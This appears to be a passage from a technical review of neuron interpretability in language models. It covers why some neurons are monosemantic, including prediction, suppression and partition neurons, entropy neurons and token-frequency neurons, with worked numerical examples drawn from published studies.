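Models trained with different learning rates (step sizes) reached practically the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons fired on most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one clean neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the cut-off for being clean. Jermyn and colleagues lean towards thinking that these solutions are separate minima with no path of equal loss between them, because they would have expected such a path to let the number of clean neurons keep drifting after the loss had levelled off.

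The clean neurons had negative biases and the mixed ones had positive biases. This makes sense because the inputs are already in superposition, and a negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its own feature stands out from the interference.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started all the biases at around −1, so low that no neuron fired and the model could not learn. A slight weight decay on the biases then moved them towards zero until the first neurons became active, and the researchers switched it off for the second half of training. The models ended up with mostly one clean neuron per feature at every learning rate tried, with no meaningful loss in accuracy. The exact starting value hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√p (−0.125 in this case), where p is the density of the features. An L1 penalty could produce about as many clean neurons, but it changes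 what training minimises, whereas the bias only changes where training begins.

Even these models kept 65 mixed neurons, one more than the number of inputs. Together, these neurons acted almost as a linear map that slightly raised each feature's output in proportion to the feature's strength. Such a map needs about one neuron per input dimension and does not benefit from giving each feature its own neuron.

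The tie did not hold when the task was to compute absolute values. Cleaner models had a lower loss there, and the negative starting bias worked reliably only with a high learning rate or a slower weight decay. More frequent features led to fewer clean neurons, the opposite of what happened in the storage model. Clean neurons began to disappear above a density of about 1/32, and almost none were left at 1/4, when 128 features were active at a time on average. The 64 inputs then held too little information to separate the features, so a neuron had no clean signal to respond to.

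Chance can also decide which feature a neuron represents without causing any mixing. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied data that falls into clusters, where a different property of the input determines the right answer in each cluster. The network gets no cluster labels. For a simple version of this problem, they prove that if the starting weights are small enough, each ReLU neuron turns early in training towards the directions that matter in one cluster. The neuron's random starting direction alone determines which cluster. Directions that mix clusters are unstable, so a slight lean towards one cluster grows.

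All clusters are equally likely, so a small number of neurons could leave some clusters without any. With 25 clusters, about 200 neurons give a 99 per cent chance that every cluster gets at least one.

In their experiments with 25 clusters, Abedsoltan and colleagues repeated training three times on the same data, varying only the starting weights and the selection of examples at each step. The share of active ReLU neurons that specialised in one cluster averaged 15.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Chance therefore decided which neurons specialised but barely changed the share that did. Not all of these neurons were clean, since only about two thirds of them got more than half of their squared activation from their own cluster.

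### When the loss favours a mixed neuron

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues argue in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that this loss can reward mixed neurons even in a network without superposition.

Their example has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present on each input, all are equally common, and each is followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Suppose it fires only on A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty when it fires, and otherwise has to give the other three a probability of 1/3 each, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model is always choosing between two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2. The table adds a silent neuron and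 the squared error of the same predictions, summed over the four tokens:

| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The mixed neuron has a lower loss than the clean one under cross-entropy, but the same loss under squared error. Bricken and colleagues note that the clean solution can have the lower squared error when some features are more important than others. This is one reason a sparse autoencoder, which is trained with squared error, can have cleaner units than the model it is used to analyze.

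The advantage of mixing grows with the number of features. With 100 equally common features, a neuron that fires on one of them lowers the loss by 0.06, and a neuron that fires on 50 lowers it by 0.69. An on-off neuron gives the model the most information when it fires half of the time, which is possible with a single feature only if that feature is common. If A is present on half of all inputs and B, C and D on a sixth each, firing on A alone gives a loss of 0.55, and firing on A and B gives 0.61. Like the frequency account, this argument therefore implies that common features should get their own neurons.

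This neuron leaves the model unable to tell A from B, whereas in the opposite pairs of the incidental account, the sign of the activation shows which feature is present. The ambiguity is worthwhile only when neurons are scarce. With three neurons, the model could give A, B and C one each and recognise D when all three are inactive, with no loss.

Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models that were clean from the start by making activations increasingly sparse, up to models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That limit ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. Partly because of these experiments, they concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, and they gave up on that approach.

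The experiments support the argument for layers where a single neuron has to handle a given input alone. In an ordinary layer, many neurons fire together and one can resolve an ambiguity left by another, so the example is weaker evidence about those layers. Arora and colleagues later found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the 2023 conclusion, although the units in a sparse set are not necessarily clean.

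### What another seed should change

These accounts predict different results when a model is retrained on the same data from another random seed. If the properties of features alone determine which ones get their own neurons, the same features should get them each time, though at different positions in the layer, since the order of neurons is arbitrary.

If sharing is incidental, a second run should produce a similar number of mixed neurons, but different features should share them. With 256 features and 256 neurons, any particular pair has a 1 in 512 chance of sharing, so most likely none of the roughly 64 pairs from the first run would recur in the second. About half of the features that had their own neuron in the first run would share one in the second.

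If the cross-entropy argument is right, common features should get their own neurons whatever the random seed. Among equally common features, the seed would decide which ones share a neuron, since pairing A with B gives the same loss as pairing A with C or D.

Jermyn and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate and starting biases can affect the number of clean neurons more than the random seed does. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different numbers of clean neurons if their training settings differed.

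Finding the same clean neurons in two models would count against incidental sharing as the main influence on those features, but chance could still have played a part. In the clustered networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues, the random initialization determines each neuron's role, yet with enough neurons, every cluster has neurons that specialize in it in nearly every run.

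## Why do neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens tend to be clean?

The last of the four proposed reasons for a clean neuron is that it acts directly on the output. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so multiplying it by the unembedding gives one number per token without running the model on any text. These numbers are the neuron's direct logit effect. They leave out the neuron's effects through later layers, so they are most accurate for neurons in the last layer.

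### A vocabulary of five tokens

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has five tokens. Many tokens in a real vocabulary begin with a space, and here "1969", "1984" and "cat" do, while the word endings "ing" and "ed" don't. Three neurons have different output vectors:

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Effect of neuron A, output (1, 0) | Effect of neuron B, output (−1, 0) | Effect of neuron C, output (0, 1) |
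|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1969" | (2.1, 1) | 2.1 | −2.1 | 1 |
| "1984" | (1.9, 1) | 1.9 | −1.9 | 1 |
| "cat" | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "ing" | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "ed" | (0.1, −1) | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

If all five logits start at 0, each token has a probability of 20 per cent. When neuron A fires with an activation of 1, the combined probability of the two years rises from 40 to 83 per cent. At the same activation, neuron B lowers it from 40 to 9 per cent, and neuron C raises the combined probability of the three tokens that begin with a space from 60 to 92 per cent. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all five would leave every probability unchanged.

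### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) named these patterns in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. A prediction neuron, like A, raises a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron, like B, lowers a coherent set instead. A partition neuron, like C, divides the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other.

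GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons and about 50,000 tokens, so the researchers needed automatic tests. They used the shape of each neuron's list, measured by its skewness and kurtosis. If z is a token's distance from the average effect in standard deviations, skewness is the average of z³ and kurtosis the average of z⁴, this time taken across tokens instead of inputs. In the simplest case, a neuron raises a fraction q of the vocabulary by the same amount and leaves the rest alone, which gives

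skewness = (1 − 2q)/√(q(1 − q))

kurtosis = 1/(q(1 − q)) − 3

If a neuron raises 1 per cent of the vocabulary, its effects across the vocabulary have a skewness of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. If it lowers those tokens instead, the skewness is −9.8 and the kurtosis is still 98. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis therefore identifies prediction and suppression neurons, and the sign of the skewness tells them apart. A neuron that raises half of the vocabulary and lowers the other half has a kurtosis of only 1, so the test for partition neurons is high variance instead.

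One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of the integers from 1700 to 2050, which mostly appear in text as years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis, and a partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of the others. Nearly all the late-layer neurons that recurred in models trained from other random seeds were one of these three kinds.

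The tests select neurons with concentrated effects, so prediction neurons have clean outputs partly by definition. We still need to explain how many neurons pass and why they occur where they do. The number depends heavily on the cut-off. Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to OLMo-7B, a model with gated neurons, and found 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons, which together make up 0.8 per cent of its 352,256 neurons. They had fixed the number of partition neurons in advance, and their kurtosis cut-off was so high that, in the simplest case, a neuron would pass only if it affected less than about 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues used a cut-off of 10 in some of their plots, which a neuron affecting 7 or 8 per cent of the vocabulary would pass.

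### Where they sit

In GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become steadily more common after about the halfway point, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five copies of the model they examined. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which alone could have produced the pattern, but five Pythia models with separate matrices gave largely the same result.

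Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint, peaked about 85 per cent of the way through the layers and then declined, while suppression neurons were most common in the final layers. In the Phi models, prediction neurons reached nearly 15 per cent of a layer and suppression neurons 25 per cent, several times their share in the other two families.

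The researchers also applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. This prediction hardly approached the final one in the first half of the network, then began to do so as prediction neurons appeared. It approached more slowly in Phi-1, which has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models. This evidence is correlational, and prediction neurons could be a by-product of whatever else changes at that depth.

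*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) separates depth from closeness to the output by comparing looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times. Many of these models then finish with a section, called the coda, that runs once. According to the paper, most of the looped models have their prediction and suppression neurons in the coda, but Ouro has them in its repeated block.

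What the neurons read also changes with depth. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models. An enrichment neuron reads a direction and adds more of it to the stream, while a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional versions, whether this happens depends on a gate vector that reads something else. Conditional enrichment dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models, and the last layers tended towards depletion. GPT-2, whose neurons have no separate gate, has most of its depletion neurons in the early layers, so this order doesn't hold for all models.

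Depletion neurons in OLMo-7B often had clean outputs. Of the 243 typical ones, 124 were also prediction or partition neurons, compared with 227 of the 121,673 typical conditional enrichment neurons. But depletion neurons were rare, and 826 of the 1,319 prediction neurons wrote in a direction that had little in common with anything they read. Most prediction neurons therefore seem to read something about the context and write a token.

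### The case for clean neurons at the output

Training determines which features the middle layers of a network represent and along which directions, and later layers adapt. At the output, the task determines the features, because the vocabulary is a fixed list, every input uses the same unembedding, and the same small sets of tokens are useful in many texts. A neuron that promotes year tokens can help after "born in", in a bibliography and in a football statistic. GPT-2 medium has about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, so the tokens' directions overlap, but training still has to make them distinguishable.

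A neuron in the last layer that promoted both years and pronouns would make pronouns more likely whenever a year should come next, and no later layer could correct the error.

How much the mistake costs depends on the token. Suppose the model gives a token the right probability, q, and a neuron then adds δ to its logit by mistake. The expected loss rises by

ln(1 + q(e^δ − 1)) − qδ

The first term is the increase in loss from taking probability away from other tokens, and the second is the reduction in loss when the token comes next. With δ = 2, a token with a probability of 5 per cent adds 0.18 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 per cent adds 0.0004, about 400 times less. Errors on common tokens therefore raise the loss more, which creates pressure during training for a neuron that handles a common token to do nothing else.

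The same formula limits the argument. The harm from boosting an unrelated token depends on that token's probability when the neuron fires, not on its overall frequency. If a neuron promotes both "1969" and "ing", and fires after "born in", the boost to "ing" barely affects the prediction because "ing" was already nearly impossible there. Converting logits into probabilities filters out some interference even after the last layer. Two sets of tokens that are never plausible in the same place could therefore share a neuron with little harm to predictions, just as features that never occur together can share a dimension.

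Rare tokens are also a problem, because they have the least need for neurons of their own according to the calculation. Yet *Emergent Specialization* (2025) studies neurons that specialise in rare tokens. It looks for them in the last layer because that layer feeds directly into the unembedding.

The arithmetic of the loss is certain, but the idea that it leads to clean neurons is conjecture. Gurnee, Lad and their colleagues measured where the neurons are in models that had already been trained. To test the idea directly, researchers could train similar networks with and without a path from a layer straight to the output and compare their neurons.

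### Does a clean list of tokens mean a clean neuron?

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) found that neurons with a single concept tend to have high kurtosis across the vocabulary. It compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that an earlier study had tied to single concepts, where removing a neuron damaged the model's knowledge of its concept. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the concept neurons also stood out for their clean lists of tokens. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training and became concentrated in the middle and final layers, so the network learns it.

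Random neurons looked quite different. The same researchers built a search that starts from a neuron's weight vector and looks for nearby directions whose effect on the vocabulary is concentrated in very few tokens. After finding one, the search masks the tokens responsible so that the next round finds a different direction. They ran it on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

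The researchers tested the directions found in the output vectors by removing one at a time, having the model turn the remaining vector into words, and counting the tokens that belonged to the removed direction. Those tokens became 87 to 90 per cent rarer. Removing a different direction from the same neuron made them 14 to 24 per cent more common. A typical output vector therefore promotes several separate groups of tokens. The number of groups is unclear because the search ran for a fixed 50 rounds per vector.

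All of these neurons add to the logits, so a direct effect on the output isn't enough to make a neuron clean. But none of them are in the last few layers, so later layers could still have corrected the interference. The output argument could therefore still hold for the final layers, though the result counts against a broader version of it.

A list of tokens can also miss a clean neuron. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without corresponding to any recognisable token. Some neurons in late layers hardly change the ranking of tokens and only adjust the model's confidence.

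### One output, many triggers

A neuron can affect one token cleanly and still fire in largely unrelated contexts, like the neuron that pushes a Llama model towards "John". In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied how this happens, using neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large whose output vectors line up closely with one token. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most, and measured how strongly each earlier attention head pushed along the neuron's input vector.

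One neuron promotes "number". One attention head activates it in text about rankings, as in "debuted at number one", and another does so when a number identifies something, as in "passport number". Another neuron promotes "as", and one of its heads contributes in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The researchers had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and used the descriptions to predict its activity on new prompts. These predictions scored 0.575 on average, where 1 is perfect, so most heads were much harder to describe than these examples.

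Rankings and identification numbers have little in common except the word that comes next, but the loss doesn't favor separating them, because firing in either context promotes the right token. The output argument therefore predicts clean effects but not clean triggers.

Sometimes the inputs that activate a unit don't suggest the tokens it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The paper compares descriptions of neurons and sparse autoencoder features written from the inputs that activate a unit with descriptions written from the tokens it promotes. The input-based descriptions better predicted what else would activate the unit, and the token-based ones better predicted what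 the model would write when the researchers switched the unit on.

Descriptions of randomly chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were tested by checking whether sentences written to match a description activated the neuron more than neutral sentences did. They did in 86 per cent of cases when the description was based on inputs that activate the neuron, and in 71 per cent when it was based on the tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. A meaningless description would succeed about half of the time, so a neuron's tokens give some information about what activates it.

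Triggers vary widely among the six neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined closely in OLMo-7B. They chose five of them for having the most concentrated token lists in their class. One neuron promotes "review" when the stream already leans towards "review". Another promotes "these" when the stream leans towards "today" or "nowadays" and away from "these", which fits the phrase "these days". A third promotes "when" if time-related words are likely but "when" isn't.

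Several neurons can also have similar output vectors. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes six neurons whose output vectors have cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73 with one another. One fires on words such as "and" and "but" in mid-clause, another on ordinals and lists, and another in prepositional phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens in GPT-2 medium. They suggest that these neurons act as an ensemble, combining slightly unreliable estimates of whether, say, a year comes next into a more reliable one.

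Lad and colleagues tested this on the ending "ing". They trained simple classifiers on the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token ended a word in "ing". Groups of neurons always did better than any single neuron, and groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better than the model's own predictions. The classifiers measure the information in the neurons, but it is still conjecture that the neurons' errors are independent and that the model combines the neurons as the classifiers did.

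If the ensemble account is right, it weakens the argument that these neurons are clean because their mistakes are harmful, since other neurons can outweigh one neuron's mistake and so each can be a little messy. It also means that a token class can have many dedicated neurons. These would be clean, but none would be the only neuron the feature uses.

### Does suppression need a neuron?

Suppression neurons seem to do harm, because they are most active when the tokens they suppress come next. For example, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that a neuron that makes years less likely fires far more often when the next token is a year. They think it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and keeps the model from being overconfident. In some Pythia models, the predictions read off the residual stream become less certain in the final layers, which fits this interpretation. In other models,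 suppression may instead remove unlikely alternatives and make the prediction more certain.

A gate would explain why the model uses neurons for this. Suppose the stream gives a year a logit of 0, 3 or 8 in three contexts, and 8 is too high. A neuron with activation ReLU(logit − 5) that subtracts its activation from the logit leaves 0 and 3 alone and turns 8 into 5. A straight-line rule can't do this, because one that keeps 3 and turns 8 into 5 would also raise 0 to 1.8, promoting a year where nothing pointed to one. Evidence against a token often has this form, because it should count only when the token is already likely.

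Gated neurons can make the condition for activating stricter. In several case studies, Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and input vectors were far from parallel but matched the same concept, which they call double checking. For example, if the concept lies along (1, 1), the gate along (1, 0) and the input along (0, 1), both vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the concept. The neuron then has a clearly positive activation only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. If both vectors lay along (1, 0), it would be half of the plane.

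Suppression therefore benefits from a nonlinear step, but neurons aren't the only components that can supply one. Some attention heads also suppress tokens, notably ones the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. Prediction needs thresholds too, so this can't explain why suppression neurons in particular are clean, or why they come last in the network.

For gated neurons, the distinction between promoting and suppressing is uncertain, because a negative activation reverses the effect. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the angle between its gate and input vectors, but warn that the guess is not very trustworthy. One of their six neurons suppresses "again" when its activation is positive. Based on its weights, it should usually activate negatively and so promote "again", and the automatic test classifies it as a prediction neuron. But on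 real text it often activates positively and suppresses "again", typically at punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead".

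## Why do models keep neurons that only adjust confidence?

The model rescales its final vector before multiplying it by the unembedding. Multiplying a neuron's output vector directly by the unembedding leaves out this rescaling. The omission makes little difference for most neurons, but a few near the end of the network act mainly through the rescaling. Their output vectors add nearly the same number to every logit, which barely changes the probabilities, yet some of these vectors are among the largest in the model.

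Gurnee and colleagues found a confidence-adjusting neuron in GPT-2 medium by looking through neurons with large weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so they should survive training only if they lower the loss. Most of these neurons fired on the first token of a text, but the one with the 15th largest weights had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. When the researchers forced its activation to high values, the ranking of the tokens hardly changed, but the probabilities spread out over more tokens. They named it an entropy neuron, after the usual measure of this spread, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

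### From a longer vector to a flatter prediction

The rescaling step, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a fixed learned scale and shift. Once the average is zero, the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length. Apart from the learned adjustments, the unembedding therefore always receives a vector of the same length, so increasing its component in one direction shrinks its components in all perpendicular directions.

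Suppose the final vector has length 10 and gives one token a logit 4 higher than another. A neuron in the last layer adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores. The new length is √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5. The normalisation now divides by a number 1.25 times as large, so every logit shrinks to 0.8 of its old value and the gap falls from 4 to 3.2. If these are the only two tokens, the favoured one drops from 98.2 to 96.1 per cent. This is the same as raising the "temperature" setting of a chatbot from 1 to 1.25. Additions of other sizes give:

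| Length added | New length | Logits multiplied by | Gap | Favoured token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 10.05 | 0.995 | 3.98 | 98.2% |
| 7.5 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 96.1% |
| 17.3 | 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 88.1% |

A small addition has almost no effect, because the new length depends on the square of the addition's size. An entropy neuron therefore needs a large output vector or a large activation.

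Flattening the prediction raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and lowers it much more when it is wrong. Adding 7.5 raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.040 if the favoured token comes next, and lowers it from 4.02 to 3.24 if the other one does. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss only if the favoured token is wrong more than 2.7 per cent of the time. The model originally gave the other token a probability of 1.8 per cent, so the neuron helps only where the model was overconfident.

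The same mechanism can sharpen a prediction. If the stream already has a component of 7.5 in the ignored direction, a neuron that adds −7.5 brings the length back from 12.5 to 10 and restores the gap of 4. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron one layer before the entropy neuron in GPT-2 medium. Its output vector points almost opposite to the entropy neuron's (cosine similarity −0.89), and raising its activation lowered the entropy. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's own activation sometimes lowered the entropy. This kind of cancellation could be one reason, but they warned that the true mechanism might be more complicated.

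### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space hardly affect those logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found these directions in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* using a singular value decomposition. It splits the space into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which is the size of the change in the logits after a step of length 1. The values dropped sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. The six entropy neurons the researchers had selected wrote almost exclusively to the directions with near-zero values, which are called an effective null space in the paper.

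Training settings affect the size of this space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the difference was largest for the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout makes a model store information redundantly, which leaves some directions unused. The space may have other uses too. They mention work by Nicola Cancedda that links the same directions to the tendency of many attention heads to attend mostly to the first token.

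Calling these directions "null" is an exaggeration, though. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaced the final vector's entire component along such directions while keeping the normalisation's divisor fixed, so any effect had to pass directly through the unembedding. This changed predictions and loss more than replacing the component along comparison directions did. A small singular value can still matter if the vector's component is large, since a value of 0.02 times a component of 50 moves the logits by 1.

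### How much of the effect runs through the normalisation?

The first experiments set the neurons' activations artificially, so they did not show whether entropy neurons do anything in ordinary text. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation at each token with its average and measured how much the loss changed, which gives the neuron's total effect. They then repeated this with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. For example, if the loss changes by 0.010 on average in the first run and by 0.002 in the second, 80 per cent of the neuron's effect acts through the normalisation.

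In GPT-2 Small, the direct effect was about the same as the total effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but much smaller for the six entropy neurons, in some cases only a small fraction of the total. About 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect ran through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent did in Pythia and Gemma. The entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma therefore do more than adjust confidence, since most of their effect on the loss comes from changing some logits relative to others. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that the models vary because of differences in architecture and training, but did not investigate these in detail.

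Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models one layer at a time, replacing the divisor with a constant and fine-tuning the model after each step. If entropy neurons work through the divisor, this should stop them working. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons still had large weights and a uniform effect on the logits, but setting them to their average activations changed nothing. In the original model, doing the same lowered the entropy by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by 0.1 per cent.

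The model without normalisation was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 0.034, up from 0.019. The entropy neurons can't explain all the differences between the two models. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in a version of GPT-2 Small that kept its normalisation, its entropy fell to that of the model without normalisation, but their losses still differed by 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, disabling the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

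This experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the neurons help. On text like that used for the fine-tuning, GPT-2 Medium without normalisation had a loss of 2.76, compared with 2.74 for a version that kept normalisation and had the same amount of fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Removing the effect of the entropy neurons along with every other use of the divisor therefore raised the loss by less than 1 per cent, although other parts of the model may have partly compensated.

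Baroni and colleagues also measured the error from treating the divisor as fixed, as the direct logit effect does. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, this error averaged about half of the true effect.

### Tilting towards common or rare words

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction towards the overall frequencies of tokens, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little information. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to these frequencies. They then looked for neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They again compared an ordinary ablation with one that held the logits' component along this frequency direction fixed. Several neurons in the last layer acted largely through this direction. Stolfo and colleagues called these token-frequency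 neurons and also found some in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

One of the neurons in Pythia 410M, number 417, moves predictions towards the token frequencies in a surprising way, by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This makes sense if the model predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the neuron subtracts 0.3 times the logarithm of each token's frequency from its logit:

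| Token | Frequency in text | Common token expected: before | After | Rare token expected: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 70% | 80% | 72% | 5% | 3% |
| "cat" | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 13% |
| "axolotl" | 10% | 5% | 8% | 80% | 84% |

A token-frequency neuron can bring one prediction closer to the token frequencies and make it less certain, but make another prediction more certain. An entropy neuron that lengthens the vector makes every prediction less certain.

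Several groups have used similar ablations to look for neurons that affect rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* found that a small group of neurons with a large influence on rare tokens forms during training, some boosting these tokens and others suppressing them. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that rare tokens involve a set of influential neurons that common tokens don't, and that these are scattered across the layer. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) measures the loss on tokens in the bottom 15 per cent by frequency, after removing extremely rare ones because they behaved inconsistently. A neuron that suppressed all common tokens would also have a large influence on rare ones, so some of these neurons may be token-frequency neurons rather than specialists in particular words.

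### Repeated text

Models can be overconfident when text repeats. When a passage appears for the second time, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. This prediction is usually right, but a different name may follow "Mr" the second time.

Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. In the second copy, the loss and the entropy fell sharply, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. The researchers then capped each neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. For neuron 2378, this reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On natural text with repeated sequences of six tokens, the reduction was up to 20 per cent. Neuron 2870 fired strongly only on the first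 few tokens of a repetition, where it is least certain that the passage will continue as before.

As in the two-token example, neuron 2378 slightly raised the loss on individual tokens when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. It also did this outside repeated passages. After the token "Mes", the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron's activation limited the loss.

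The researchers traced the neuron's activation back to the induction heads. Its average activation in the second copy was about 9. It fell to about 4 when they effectively switched off the strongest induction head by making it attend only to the first token. It was still about 8 when they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, which keeps any general signal of repetition but removes information about particular tokens. The neuron thus seems to respond mostly to the fact that text is repeating, not to which tokens repeat. The signal probably passes through other components, since the induction heads had little direct influence on five of the six neurons.

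Token-frequency neurons had the opposite effect on repeated text. Limiting neuron 417 and two others in Pythia 410M to their usual activation made the model's predictions less certain, so the extra activation had been increasing certainty. This may be because, as the table shows, shifting probability towards rare tokens makes a prediction more certain when the token to be copied is rare.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also affect what a model copies. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the model can either copy "Italy" or answer "France" from what it learned in training. The entropy neurons made up at most 0.2 per cent of the last layer's neurons. Setting them to their average activation changed the source of the answer in only 0.1 to 1 per cent of prompts.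 In three of the models, though, this effect was larger than that of about 98 or 99 per cent of random sets of the same number of neurons.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but their results support a narrower claim. When these neurons were ablated in Llama-3-8B, 6.2 per cent of the answers that were neither copied from the context nor known to the model switched to the copied answer. Only 0.5 per cent of the known answers did, a smaller share than when random neurons were ablated. The model always output its most likely token, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which token is most likely. Llama's version of the normalisation adds no shift afterwards, so the switches must have come from the neurons' remaining direct effects on the logits.

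### An output without a topic

An entropy neuron is clean by the output measure, since it makes predictions flatter without favouring any particular token, but it looks mixed by the input measure. The passages that activate neuron 2378 include repeated text of any kind and the start of an unusual word. The model's prediction seems to be too confident in all of them, which depends on the model as well as the text. If two models were overconfident in different places, their entropy neurons would have to fire on different tokens, so a search for neurons that fire on the same inputs after retraining could miss them.

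Importance and frequency both help explain why training keeps a separate neuron for adjusting confidence. The normalisation acts on every prediction, so correcting overconfidence can be useful almost anywhere, even if it reduces the loss only slightly on each token. In GPT-2, these neurons have large weights despite weight decay, which is evidence that they are important. The weights don't provide that evidence in Llama-3-8B, where Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons have smaller output vectors than other neurons.

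Sharing an entropy neuron with another feature should also do more harm than sharing a neuron with a narrow trigger, because an entropy neuron fires in many kinds of context. If it also promoted "the", it would often do so where "the" was plausible. This applies the argument from direct effects on the output to a neuron that adjusts confidence while having almost none. Nobody has tested this by training models with and without a usable null space.

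The need for a nonlinear gate explains less about why models keep these neurons. Normalisation does the division that flattens the prediction, and an attention head could also write to the ignored directions. A neuron can control when this happens, but Stolfo and colleagues suggest that earlier components may already combine the relevant signals, such as an active induction head and a current token that has appeared before.

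Further training seems to leave these neurons in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, which often differ from the base models in confidence. It picked ten entropy neurons from the last layer of each model and found that the sets largely overlapped and the neurons had similar weights. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But it compared weights, not activations, and a neuron with an unchanged output vector could fire more or less often after the extra training.

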